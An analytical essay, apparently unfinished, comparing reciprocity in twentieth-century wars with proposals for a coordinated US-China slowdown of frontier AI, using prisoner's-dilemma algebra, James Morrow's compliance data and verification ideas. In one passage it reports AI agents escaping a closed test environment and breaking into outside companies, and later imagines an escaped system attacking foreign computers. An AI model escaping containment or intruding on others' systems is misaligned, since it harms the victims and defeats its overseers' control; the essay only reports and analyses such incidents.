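# Reciprocal Restraint in War and in Frontier AI Development: Where the Comparison Fails and Where It Holds

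## The question, and how reciprocity can enforce restraint

The laws of war are the treaties and customs that limit how states may fight, for example by protecting prisoners and civilians or by forbidding certain weapons. No court can force warring states to obey them, and a government fighting for its survival has strong reasons to break a rule if that would help it win. Yet enemies have kept some of these rules, at least for a time. Britain and Germany both held large stocks of poison gas during the Second World War, but neither used it on the other's troops, partly because each expected the other to retaliate with gas.

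Reciprocity means keeping a rule on condition that the other side keeps it, and answering the other side's violations with one's own. Its record in war is mixed. The political scientist James Morrow found it strongest where both sides had ratified the same treaty. But reciprocity needs no authority above the parties, which makes it interesting well outside war too.

The governments and companies behind frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) are in a similar position. Many of the people who build these systems think that development may soon become too fast to control, and that anyone who slowed down alone would lose too much. There is no world government that could slow everyone at once. Could rival AI powers hold one another to a limit, as enemies at war sometimes have?

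There appears to be no literature comparing reciprocal restraint in war with reciprocal restraint in AI development. People who write about slowing AI usually look to nuclear weapons for a precedent. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some experts favour a deal like nuclear arms control, with mutual limits and verification (procedures for checking that the other party is keeping the agreement). Comparing AI with the laws of war therefore requires combining research on wartime compliance with a much newer set of proposals, petitions and news reports about AI.

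### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model of the problem called the prisoner's dilemma. Two states face each other, and each must either comply with a limit or violate it. Suppose that the outcomes are worth the following to them:

| | B complies | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
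| **A violates** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A state that violates alone gets 5, because it gains an edge over a rival that is holding back. If both comply, each gets 3. If both violate, neither has an edge and the benefits of the limit are gone, so each gets 1. A state that complies alone gets 0. Game theorists label these payoffs T (temptation, 5), R (reward, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (the "sucker's payoff", 0). The units are arbitrary, but the ranking of the four numbers creates the dilemma, and the gaps between them determine how hard it is to escape.

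If the two states meet only once, A does better by violating, whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B complies, and 1 instead of 0 if B violates. The same is true for B, so both violate and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3.

Repetition can change the result, since a state that violates today may lose the other's compliance tomorrow. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two states play round after round, and a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the next round counts compared with the present one. A payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 3δ today, and in the round after that it is worth 3δ². A low δ may reflect impatience, as with a government that thinks only of the next election, or doubt that there will be a next round. If a war has a 90% chance each month of lasting another month, even a perfectly patient government should act as if δ were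 0.9.

Now suppose that each state follows a strategy of permanent retaliation: it complies until the first violation and never complies again. This is the harshest threat that a state can make in kind. A state that goes on complying receives R in every round, which adds up to

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A state that violates receives T once. From the next round on the other side violates too, and the best remaining choice is to keep violating, for P each time:

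T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good as violating when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) turns that comparison into R ≥ T(1 − δ) + δP, and collecting the terms in δ leaves the basic condition for restraint:

**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**

With the payoffs above this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A few values show how quickly the balance shifts:

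| Discount factor δ | Value of complying throughout | Value of violating now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

A violator gains 2 once (5 instead of 3) and then loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). When δ is 0.5, the later losses add up to exactly 2 in today's terms, so the violator breaks even. If the future counts for more (δ above 0.5), the violator loses more than it gains.

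A state might prefer a milder rule than permanent retaliation. The best known is tit-for-tat, which means complying first and then copying the other side's last move. A violator can return to good standing by complying for one round while the other side retaliates. It receives 5 and then 0 before both sides return to 3, whereas complying in those two rounds would have brought it 3 and 3. Violating once is unattractive only if 5 + 0δ is no more than 3 + 3δ, so δ must be at least 2/3. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat therefore works only between states that care more about the future than permanent retaliation would require.

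Two qualifications apply to both strategies. First, a high δ makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each side expects the other to violate in every round, violating is the best reply for both, however patient they are. Each side therefore needs some reason to expect the other to comply, and a treaty that states the limit can help supply one. Second, both strategies require that neither side know which round will be the last. Both sides would violate in a known last round, because no later round would remain in which to punish them. Expecting this, they would also violate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Wars rarely have a known end date. An AI race might have something close to one if the competitors came to believe that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that the side behind could no longer punish or catch the side ahead.

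### What the condition takes for granted

The figure of 0.5 rests on four assumptions that the algebra hides.

The violator collects 5 for only one round, because the other side sees the violation at once and changes its conduct in the next round. If the violation stayed secret for several rounds, the violator would collect 5 in each of them before the losses began.

Retaliation also follows every violation and nothing else, which assumes that violations are unmistakable. In practice there is noise, meaning errors in judging what the other side did, including violations its government did not order. Suppose two states are playing tit-for-tat and one wrongly concludes that the other has committed a violation. It retaliates, the other copies the retaliation a round later, and they keep taking turns. Each then averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. Under permanent retaliation, the same mistake leaves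 both with 1 a round for ever.

The gain from violating is also fixed. It is 5 in whichever round the violation occurs, and it does not make the violator stronger afterwards. A soldier who shoots a prisoner gains little that his army can build on. A technical lead may be different, since a state can use it to gain a larger one.

Finally, the victim must still be able to respond. In the model, the injured state can cut the violator's payoff from 3 to 1 whenever and for as long as it likes. A state that has lost the means to retaliate cannot do this, whatever it threatened beforehand.

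How far AI resembles war therefore depends on how soon each side would notice a violation, whether it would recognise it as one, how much the violator would gain in the meantime and how the other side could still respond. The comparison also depends on the ranking of the payoffs. Someone who thinks that an uncontrolled AI system would endanger its own maker may doubt that violating alone is worth 5, or even 3, in which case the temptation to violate shrinks or disappears.

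### What restraint in AI would consist of

In war, the forbidden act is often clear-cut and easy to name, such as firing a gas shell. AI development has no agreed equivalent, and the candidates would restrain different things.

In the 2026 debate, "pacing" means deliberately slowing or limiting frontier AI development. An agreement on pacing would need a threshold that separates permitted from forbidden development. The threshold could be an amount of computation, so that nobody may train a model with more than a given number of operations, or a measured ability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, takes the second approach. It proposes that developers coordinate based on evaluations, which test whether a model can do particular dangerous things. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that developers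 should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is strong support for the principle, but "sufficiently" does not specify a threshold.

More recent proposals concentrate on automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing their successors. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. These steps would prepare for a limit more than impose one. A promise to test models before release, or to keep a human in charge of military decisions, governs how states or companies use a system but leaves them free to build a stronger one.

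The need for reciprocity also depends on who the parties are. Rival companies in one country have a government above them, and many of their staff want that government to act. According to Nolan, experts say the labs are looking for neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The US government already has some power to do this. In the summer of 2026, export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of use for several weeks. American companies would need to rely on reciprocity among themselves unless the US government imposed a limit by law.

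The United States and China have no authority above them, and their relationship most resembles that of states at war, but the comparison is still imperfect. Each government would be making promises on behalf of companies, much as a state at war answers for soldiers it does not constantly watch. The two-player model also leaves out everyone else. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, García Herrero (2026) pointed out that the rest of the world, including Europe, is not part of the conversation. Open-weight models create a further difficulty because anyone can download and run them, which spreads advanced abilities to people neither government controls.

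### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

During the summer it became common to describe frontier developers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the term for a situation in which everyone might be safer if all slowed together, but a lab or country that slowed alone would risk commercial, strategic and technological defeat. On 4 June Anthropic had become the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident.

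A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible if one became necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. In the central passage, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

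The heads of the companies went further in September. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that in an essay on 12 September, Amodei called for a global slowdown, independent auditors and international cooperation on rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI, quickly agreed that the pace should be slower.

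This was a remarkable show of unity among competitors, but it may not prove that they would restrain themselves in practice. Every player in a prisoner's dilemma prefers mutual compliance to mutual violation, so a company can easily say that all should slow down together. It would be harder for a company to hold back if it suspected that a rival had not.

The calls met two easily confused objections in Washington, one of which concerns China. Axios reported that US policymakers, like the labs themselves, feared that a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China. This fear assumes that China would not pause too. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, argued in November that American labs had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The fear of slowing alone is the fear of receiving 0 in the table. It is a good argument against one-sided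 restraint, but it counts against a conditional agreement only if the United States could not detect or answer a Chinese violation. Bessent's argument is broader, because an agreement that bound both sides might also stop the United States from extending its lead.

President Trump's objection is more basic. After Amodei's essay, he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). At a meeting with President Xi Jinping in November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). If he is right, the two countries gain nothing by both complying. Each would prefer to keep competing, so there would be no dilemma for reciprocity to solve.

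### The talks between the United States and China

As of early December 2026, no agreement between governments or between companies limits frontier AI development. The United States and China have agreed only to talk and to warn each other of accidents.

Xi visited Washington in late September. Statements from the visit, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text refers to AI. In most writing, superintelligence means something far more capable than today's systems, so the difference could matter if the two governments had to define a threshold. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported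 no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the working-level contacts were worth having.

Such a channel could be useful to a future agreement. An attack that nobody ordered is the sort of noise that can set off needless retaliation. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked computers abroad, a quick message might persuade the other government that the attack was not deliberate. But the channel does not limit development, so neither side has anything to violate yet. It is also unclear how the channel would work. On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not settle who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert,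 as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance reported the outcome under a broad title, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) is more specific. According to Bessent, the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He added that this had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, which would continue. The agreement limits how AI is used, so both states can keep it while building more capable systems as fast as they can.

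In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Such measures may slow China, but they require nothing of American developers and give China nothing in return for holding back, so they are not reciprocity in the sense used here. García Herrero had concluded after the September summit that neither government intended to slow down, and the Shenzhen meeting gave little reason to revise that judgement. Xi publicly appealed for human control and cooperation on safety, which a government can support without accepting a slower pace. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce among the issues left unresolved in Shenzhen.

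## How reciprocity worked in twentieth-century wars

Much of the statistical evidence on reciprocity in war comes from James Morrow of the University of Michigan. He published his main findings in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) and expanded them into a book, *Order within Anarchy* (2014). The figures below are from draft chapters of that book, which he presented in November 2009 at New York University's Institute for International Law and Justice (IILJ) as part of its *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009). The published versions report the same main patterns, but individual figures may differ.

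### A treaty as a shared expectation

Morrow starts from the idea of an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that nobody wants to depart from as long as the others keep to it. For restraint to be an equilibrium, each side must do best by complying when the other complies, and each must expect the other to comply. Morrow calls this shared expectation a "common conjecture".

A treaty draws a line between permitted and forbidden acts, and a state that ratifies it publicly accepts that line. A treaty can fail because a state refuses to accept it, as Japan did when it declined to ratify the 1929 convention on prisoners of war, or because a state accepts it and later finds an advantage in breaking it.

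The law professor Eric Posner summarised the second point in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, a review of the book. According to Posner, governments follow the law when the enemy's retaliation would be worse than the temporary gain from violating it alone. Reciprocity therefore cannot protect a rule that puts one side at a disadvantage, because that side would prefer that neither side kept it.

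### Three linked games

A treaty binds governments, but it is mostly soldiers who comply with it or violate it. Morrow therefore built one model of the contest between governments, another of soldiers meeting on the battlefield, and a third of an army's control over its own men.

For the contest between governments, Morrow (2009), in *Modeling Minutia*, treats a war as a series of battles. Each battle moves the front one step towards victory for the winner, and either government can surrender before the next one. Violating the rules raises a side's chance of winning a battle by some amount r. It also costs the violator an amount d and makes the war more costly for the enemy. Without any agreement, a government will violate when

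**(value of its position after a win) − (value of its position after a loss) > d/r**

The left-hand side is what the government has at stake in the battle. It grows as victory comes closer, because a win that ends the war is worth more than a win with twenty battles still to fight.

Reciprocity is useful only when two governments face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gain by violating a treaty but both would be worse off if both did. If neither would gain by violating it, they do not need the treaty. If only one would gain, the other cannot deter it, because a threat to retaliate is not believable when retaliating would hurt the government making the threat.

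Even then, restraint is hard to keep up when one side is a single battle away from winning. Suppose that victory is worth 1 and that this side wins the battle with probability q if it complies. If it loses the battle, fighting on is worth C under the rules and a smaller amount, W, without them. It will keep the agreement only if

**(1 − q)(C − W) ≥ r(1 − W) − d**

The left-hand side is the expected cost of retaliation. It contains the factor (1 − q) because the enemy can retaliate only if the war goes on. For example, if C = 0.4, W = 0.2, r = 0.1 and d = 0.02, the net gain from violating, on the right, is 0.06. A side with an even chance of winning the battle faces an expected cost of 0.10, so it complies. If its chance of winning rises to 80% and nothing else changes, the expected cost falls to 0.04, and it violates. The chance that the war goes on corresponds to δ here, and a developer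 one step from a decisive advantage would face much the same temptation.

In the battlefield model, by contrast, soldiers from the two armies meet in random pairs and never see the same opponent again, so nobody can punish an earlier violation. Suppose that two soldiers each get 0 if both hold back and each lose 1 if both violate. If only one violates, he gains 0.1, minus a personal reluctance that varies evenly across the army from 0 to 1, and the victim loses 1.2. Under Morrow's equations, these armies could settle into any of three stable patterns, in which about 13%, 77% or 100% of soldiers violate. The soldiers and their temptations are the same in all three, and only their expectations differ. A soldier who expects to meet a violator will violate to protect himself. If the victim loses 1.5 instead of 1.2, the two milder patterns disappear and everyone violates.

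Morrow stresses that expectations drive this game, "not reciprocity". He gives an example from the Pacific, where Japanese soldiers sometimes pretended to surrender to lure Americans into the open. American troops began to ignore white flags and stopped taking prisoners. They may have done so only because the next white flag might be a trap, with no thought of teaching Japan to keep the rules.

In the last model, a government wants its soldiers to comply and decides how closely to watch them. Watching costs money, and each arrest removes a soldier from the front. If violations are cheap enough to detect, the government's best policy is to watch closely enough to deter every soldier; otherwise, it is not to watch at all. Even a government that wants to keep a treaty may therefore leave violations unpunished.

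Morrow predicted that, in the contest between governments, a state that can gain by breaking the rules would do so from the first day, because waiting forfeits some of the gain. If the first violation does come late, he expected the winning side to commit it, because that side has the most at stake in the next battle and the least to fear afterwards. This prediction is unusual because people more often expect a desperate loser to break the rules.

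### How Morrow measured compliance

To test these ideas, Morrow and Hyeran Jo collected data on wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. They divided each war into pairs of enemies and treated allies under a single command as one party. Each case in the data is one side's conduct towards one enemy on one issue, such as France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War.

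The nine issues are aerial bombing, armistices, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners of war, the wounded, and declarations of war. Morrow studied declarations of war separately because a state declares war only once and the enemy has no chance to reciprocate.

For each case, the researchers judged how serious and how frequent the violations were over the whole war. Morrow then sorted the cases into four levels:

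- full compliance, with no reported violations;
- high compliance, with only minor violations or infrequent major ones;
- low compliance, with major violations that were common but did not make the rule meaningless;
- noncompliance, with major violations on such a scale that the rule no longer counted.

Of the 947 cases in the IILJ draft with usable evidence, 41% fell into the first group, 32% into the second, 21% into the third and 6% into the last. States therefore kept the rules fully or fairly well in almost three-quarters of cases. The true share may be lower, because armies hide atrocities and historians know little about some of the smaller wars. Where the researchers had evidence about only one side, they usually assumed that the other had behaved like a reasonably disciplined army. Morrow repeated the main analyses without these assumed grades and found similar patterns.

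A more serious drawback is that a single grade for a whole war cannot show who violated first or whether the enemy responded. Morrow would have preferred a complete chronological list of violations, but he judged that nobody could compile one for even a small set of these wars.

### How closely enemies matched each other

Enemies tended to receive similar grades. Each row below covers all the cases in which one side received a given grade and shows how often the other side received each grade. The percentages come from 533 pairs in the IILJ draft, with each pair counted once from each side.

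| One side's compliance | Other side: full | Other side: high | Other side: low | Other side: noncompliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full** | 69% | 27% | 4% | 1% |
| **High** | 25% | 52% | 18% | 5% |
| **Low** | 7% | 39% | 41% | 12% |
| **Noncompliance** | 3% | 37% | 40% | 20% |

The two sides had the same grade in 54% of cases, compared with about 33% if enemies' grades had been unrelated. In more than 90% of cases, their grades were within one level of each other.

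This is good evidence of a connection, but states were not simply copying each other. When one side ignored a rule altogether, the other did the same only a fifth of the time. Morrow writes that reciprocity in the laws of war is "not a tit-for-tat process".

Suppose that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the victim of a violation retaliates in only half of the later rounds. The violator then gets 5 in half of those rounds and 1 in the rest, an average of 3, which is what it would have earned by complying. It also keeps the extra gain from the first round, so the threat of retaliation deters nobody, however patient. Yet states at war did show restraint, although their enemies' responses were uneven. Either many violations were worth less than the 5 in the model, or something besides retaliation was holding states back.

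Matching grades can also have causes other than reciprocity. A long and bitter war may brutalise both armies, and two well-trained armies may behave well without watching each other. Morrow did find more violations in wars with heavier casualties. He controlled for casualties and several other factors, including relative power, type of government and which side started the war. He also used a statistical technique (instrumental variables) meant to separate each side's effect on the other's conduct. The two sides' conduct was still linked after these adjustments. But the technique needs outside factors that influence only one side's conduct, and Morrow acknowledged that he had few of them.

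The data also cannot show how often the threat of retaliation worked, because a state that feared retaliation and a state that never wanted to violate the rules would have the same record of compliance.

Morrow listed 16 exceptions, in which one side kept a rule that its enemy was breaking badly. In most of them, the restrained side had little ability to respond in kind. In six or seven, it seems to have chosen not to, mostly in cases about the treatment of wounded enemies. Very few states, then, kept a rule out of principle when they were suffering major violations and could have responded in kind.

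### What ratification added

The 2007 article, the 2009 draft and the 2014 book all report that reciprocity was stronger when both enemies had ratified the same treaty (joint ratification). This is Morrow's best-known result and the one most relevant to anyone designing an AI agreement, but it is less obvious in the data than one might expect.

Using statistical models, Morrow estimated that joint ratification roughly doubled the response to an enemy's violations, but in the raw figures ratification hardly seems to matter. States complied fully in 42% of cases under joint ratification and in 39% of the others. The average gap between enemies' grades was half a level whether both or neither had ratified.

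Simple comparisons might hide a real effect. No state has ever ratified a treaty on aerial bombing, so comparing ratified with unratified rules partly means comparing different kinds of warfare. Stronger reciprocity can also raise or lower compliance, because it discourages the first violation but makes the response harsher if deterrence fails. Still, a result that depends on the choice of statistical controls deserves less confidence than one that is clear in the raw figures.

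It is also unclear how much the treaties changed states' behavior, because states that intend to keep a rule are more likely to ratify it. Morrow accepts this and regards it as part of how treaties work, since ratification helps distinguish states that mean to comply from those that do not. If that is the main benefit, pressing a reluctant government to sign would achieve less than the average effect of ratification suggests.

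Compliance looked worst where only one side had ratified the relevant treaty. On a scale that adds the two enemies' compliance scores, from 2 (both comply fully) to 8 (neither complies), these pairs averaged 4.2, compared with about 3.8 when both or neither had ratified. Morrow concluded that one-sided restraint "is not a good thing". His regressions support this only in part, because once he controlled for the issue and other factors, pairs with one ratifier did no worse than pairs with none, and perhaps slightly better.

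The effect also depended on the type of government. Democracies that had ratified a treaty violated it less, even when the enemy had not ratified. Democracies that had not ratified committed more violations than other states, and aerial bombing accounts for only about a third of that difference. For nondemocracies, ratifying alone made no measurable difference, and only joint ratification was associated with more restraint. If the pattern carried over to AI, the United States could learn little from China's signature unless the United States signed too.

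One possible reason for the difference is that voters punish leaders who break public commitments. The legal scholar Adam Chilton tested whether public opinion creates such pressure with a survey experiment, reported in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*. The results gave "qualified support" to the view that democracies may comply when they expect the enemy to reciprocate.

Germany's conduct in the Second World War shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a treaty. Chilton points out in *Gaming the Laws of War* that Germany had ratified the treaties on prisoners but treated prisoners very differently on the western and eastern fronts. Joint ratification might explain this, because Britain and the United States had ratified the 1929 convention and the Soviet Union had not. But the Nazi leadership also regarded the war in the east as a racial struggle, and that alone could have produced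 the difference.

Morrow expected clearer rules to strengthen reciprocity as well, since each side would know when to respond. He found little sign of this where both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, but the test was weak because only ten such cases involved violations whose illegality was in dispute. Posner also thought that unclear rules could cause cooperation to break down, and noted that precise rules are hard to write in advance.

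### Which rules held

The subject of a rule affected compliance at least as much as the enemy's behaviour did. The figures below come from the same 533 pairs. The last column uses the 2-to-8 scale, where lower numbers mean better compliance.

| Issue | Pairs | Pairs with any violation | Average for both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 23% | 2.5 |
| Armistices | 34 | 62% | 3.3 |
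| Aerial bombing | 80 | 75% | 3.4 |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 76% | 3.6 |
| Cultural property | 33 | 97% | 4.2 |
| The wounded | 59 | 97% | 4.2 |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 93% | 4.6 |
| Civilians | 90 | 98% | 5.1 |

Morrow attributes the order to how easily individuals can violate each rule. A soldier cannot use gas unless his commanders supply it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian. Violations at sea or from the air fall in between, because an officer usually has to decide on them. When soldiers can easily act alone, an enemy will find it harder to tell whether a violation was government policy or a crime the government did not want.

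Chemical weapons have the best record of compliance, but the figures probably overstate it. The researchers recorded full compliance whenever the standard histories mentioned no use of gas. They included states that had no chemical weapons because they assumed any state could have made some. A government that never considered using gas therefore counts the same as one that held back for fear of retaliation.

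When states did use gas, the use was often one-sided. Among pairs with at least one violation, the average gap in compliance between enemies was a full level for chemical weapons, wider than for any other issue. Some victims had no gas to retaliate with. The ban on gas, the rule that states kept best, is thus a poor example of retaliation in action, although the threat of retaliation may partly explain why so few states used gas at all.

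In the statistical models, compliance with rules on the treatment of civilians was about one level lower than compliance with rules on chemical weapons. An enemy's shift from full compliance to noncompliance had roughly the same effect when both sides had ratified the treaty. For AI, what an agreement forbids could matter as much as whom it includes.

Morrow also looked for retaliation across issues, such as bombing cities because the enemy had mistreated prisoners. He compared the conduct his model did not explain on one issue with the enemy's unexplained conduct on another. Of the 28 links he tested, five were statistically significant at the 10% level, when chance alone would have produced about three, and two of the five ran in the opposite direction from retaliation. States seem to have answered violations mainly on the issue where they occurred, though there could be individual exceptions.

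### When violations came

Morrow's prediction about timing was half right. The estimated daily risk that a side would first violate a given rule was highest at the start of a war. It fell by more than a third within ten days and by more than half within a month, and after a year it was about an eighth of its original level. The cumulative risk still rose, from about 15% after one month to more than 40% after a year in wars that lasted that long.

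Some early violations fit the idea that states seize an advantage as soon as they can. In August 1914, France began seizing German merchant ships although a Hague convention protected them. Germany could do little in return because the British navy had confined the German fleet to port. Within a month, Germany had lost almost two-thirds of its merchant shipping to seizure or internment in neutral harbours. Morrow examined 17 early and serious first violations that his model had not predicted. He judged that in at least 11, the violator would have gained on balance even if the victim had retaliated.

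But some early violations have a simpler explanation. Armies start taking prisoners and entering towns in the first battles, so many opportunities for violations arise at once. Some of Morrow's dates are also for minor first violations, which may not have been planned.

The other half of the prediction failed. Morrow found nine substantial first violations that came after at least a year of war. The violator was clearly losing in only one, when Serbia's retreating army marched about 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners over the Albanian mountains in late 1915. It was clearly winning in none, and in five neither side had the upper hand. Iraq's use of gas against Iran, which was gaining ground at the time, comes closest to the familiar picture of a losing side breaking a rule to avoid defeat.

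Once one side had violated a rule, the other usually followed quickly. Morrow estimated that the second side had about a five-in-six chance of committing a violation within five days and a 95% chance within a month. These figures do not measure how quickly governments decided to retaliate. Two armies in the same battle may both kill prisoners that week without either having heard what the other did. Morrow left out pairs in which both sides first violated on the same day, but this removes only the most obvious coincidences. He noted that the later violations need not have been retaliation and advised readers to treat this part of the analysis conservatively.

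The early peak may be the more useful finding for an AI agreement. If the same pattern held, the agreement would face its hardest test when it took effect, before either side had a record of compliance, so the parties would need a way to notice violations from the first day.

### Reciprocity in law and in practice

The law has moved away from reciprocity. The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare applied only if every state in the war had joined it, so if one had not, none of the others were bound by it. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 require their parties to respect them "in all circumstances". Each also forbids reprisals, which are otherwise illegal acts meant to force an enemy to obey the law again, against the people it protects. A state may not mistreat its prisoners even if the enemy mistreated prisoners first.

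This departs from the usual law of treaties. Under the Vienna Convention of 1969, a serious breach by one party generally allows the other to suspend a treaty between them. But the convention exempts rules in humanitarian treaties that protect people, because retaliation would fall on prisoners and civilians, who did not commit the violation and usually could not have prevented it.

Some elements of reciprocity remain. Many states joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned chemical weapons in war, on the condition that it would stop binding them towards an enemy that used such weapons. For those states, the ban was only a promise not to use gas first. A 1977 treaty extended the ban on reprisals to protect civilians in general, but Britain reserved the right to take reprisals for serious and deliberate attacks on its own civilians. A hospital can also lose its protection if soldiers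 fight from it and ignore a warning to stop.

Soldiers and governments have often acted reciprocally, whatever the treaties allowed. The IILJ draft gives several examples. American medics in the Second World War armed themselves after repeated German attacks, at the risk of losing their protected status. In 1914, France interned 45,000 German and Austrian civilians. After the German public learned of this, Germany began to intern French civilians.

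Retaliation did not always serve to enforce a rule, even when officials said it did. Japan's Enemy Airmen Act of 1942 made air raids on Japan punishable by death, and an officer later testified that it was meant to prevent further raids. On 15 August 1945, after Emperor Hirohito had announced the surrender and there were no more raids to deter, that officer and others beheaded captured American airmen at Fukuoka.

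The humanitarian exception would probably not cover an agreement to limit frontier AI. If one party broke the agreement, the other could ordinarily suspend it and resume development, without having to harm prisoners or civilians. Retaliation would be easier to justify legally than in war, although faster development might still endanger people in countries that had kept the agreement.

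## How soon a violation is noticed

The victims of a violation in war usually notice it at once. Soldiers caught in a gas attack know what has happened, and a government learns within hours that enemy bombers have hit a city. It can start planning to retaliate in kind the same day.

Prison camps lie behind enemy lines, so news from them travels slowly or not at all. In the spring of 1940 the Soviet secret police shot thousands of captured Polish officers. The world learned of the killings only in April 1943, when Germany announced that it had found mass graves at Katyn.

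Even an attack on troops in the field can take years to prove. Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and within two months Iran alleged that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons. Outside experts documented such use only in March 1984, when a team sent by the UN Secretary-General visited Iran and identified mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun. Part of the delay may be because there was little to find at first, since Iraq's large-scale use began in 1983.

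Iran knew what had injured its soldiers, but it needed a UN team to persuade other governments, which it depended on because it had little or no gas of its own. The delay that matters therefore depends on who has to respond. A government that can respond to a violation itself needs only enough evidence to convince itself, while one that relies on allies must wait for evidence it can show them.

### What a delay does to the condition for restraint

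Let k be the number of rounds a violation continues before the other side notices and responds. In the basic model k is 1. With a longer delay, a violator facing permanent retaliation collects T for k rounds and P in every round after that, which adds up to

[T(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏP]/(1 − δ).

Complying is still worth R/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good as violating when

**δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**

The right-hand side is the same as before, and with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it is still 0.5. But δ is below 1, so δᵏ shrinks with every round of delay. If δ is 0.9, then δ⁶ is 0.53 and δ⁷ is 0.48. Restraint survives a delay of six rounds and fails at seven. More patient states can tolerate much longer delays:

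| Discount factor δ | Longest delay that still deters |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 round |
| 0.8 | 3 rounds |
| 0.9 | 6 rounds |
| 0.95 | 13 rounds |
| 0.99 | 68 rounds |

In practice, a violator does not know when the other side will find out. Suppose that in each round there is a probability p that the other side notices and retaliates from the next round on. The same comparison then gives

p ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/[δ(R − P)].

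With the standard payoffs and δ at 0.9, p must be at least 1/9, or about 11%. At that minimum, a violation would last nine rounds on average, which is longer than the fixed delay of six that the same states could tolerate. The violator might escape notice for twenty rounds, but the other side might also stop complying after one. Because later rounds count for less, the risk of early discovery outweighs the chance of a very late one. Monitoring can therefore deter violations even if it is sometimes slow, as long as the violator risks discovery in every round.

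### What an outsider can see of AI development

A company that trains a forbidden model does not injure anyone in the rival country, at least at first. That country has no victim to report the violation, so it has to look for it.

Hardware is the most visible part of AI development. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists computing power among the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced AI requires it. Frontier developers need large numbers of specialised chips, which need buildings, cooling equipment and a great deal of electricity.

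Outsiders can already learn a lot from these traces without secret information. The research group Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity of American sites from land-use maps, gas-turbine permits and images of cooling equipment, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The proposal *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* would add clues used in money-laundering investigations, such as shell companies and split-up import orders, as well as job advertisements and requests for grid connections.

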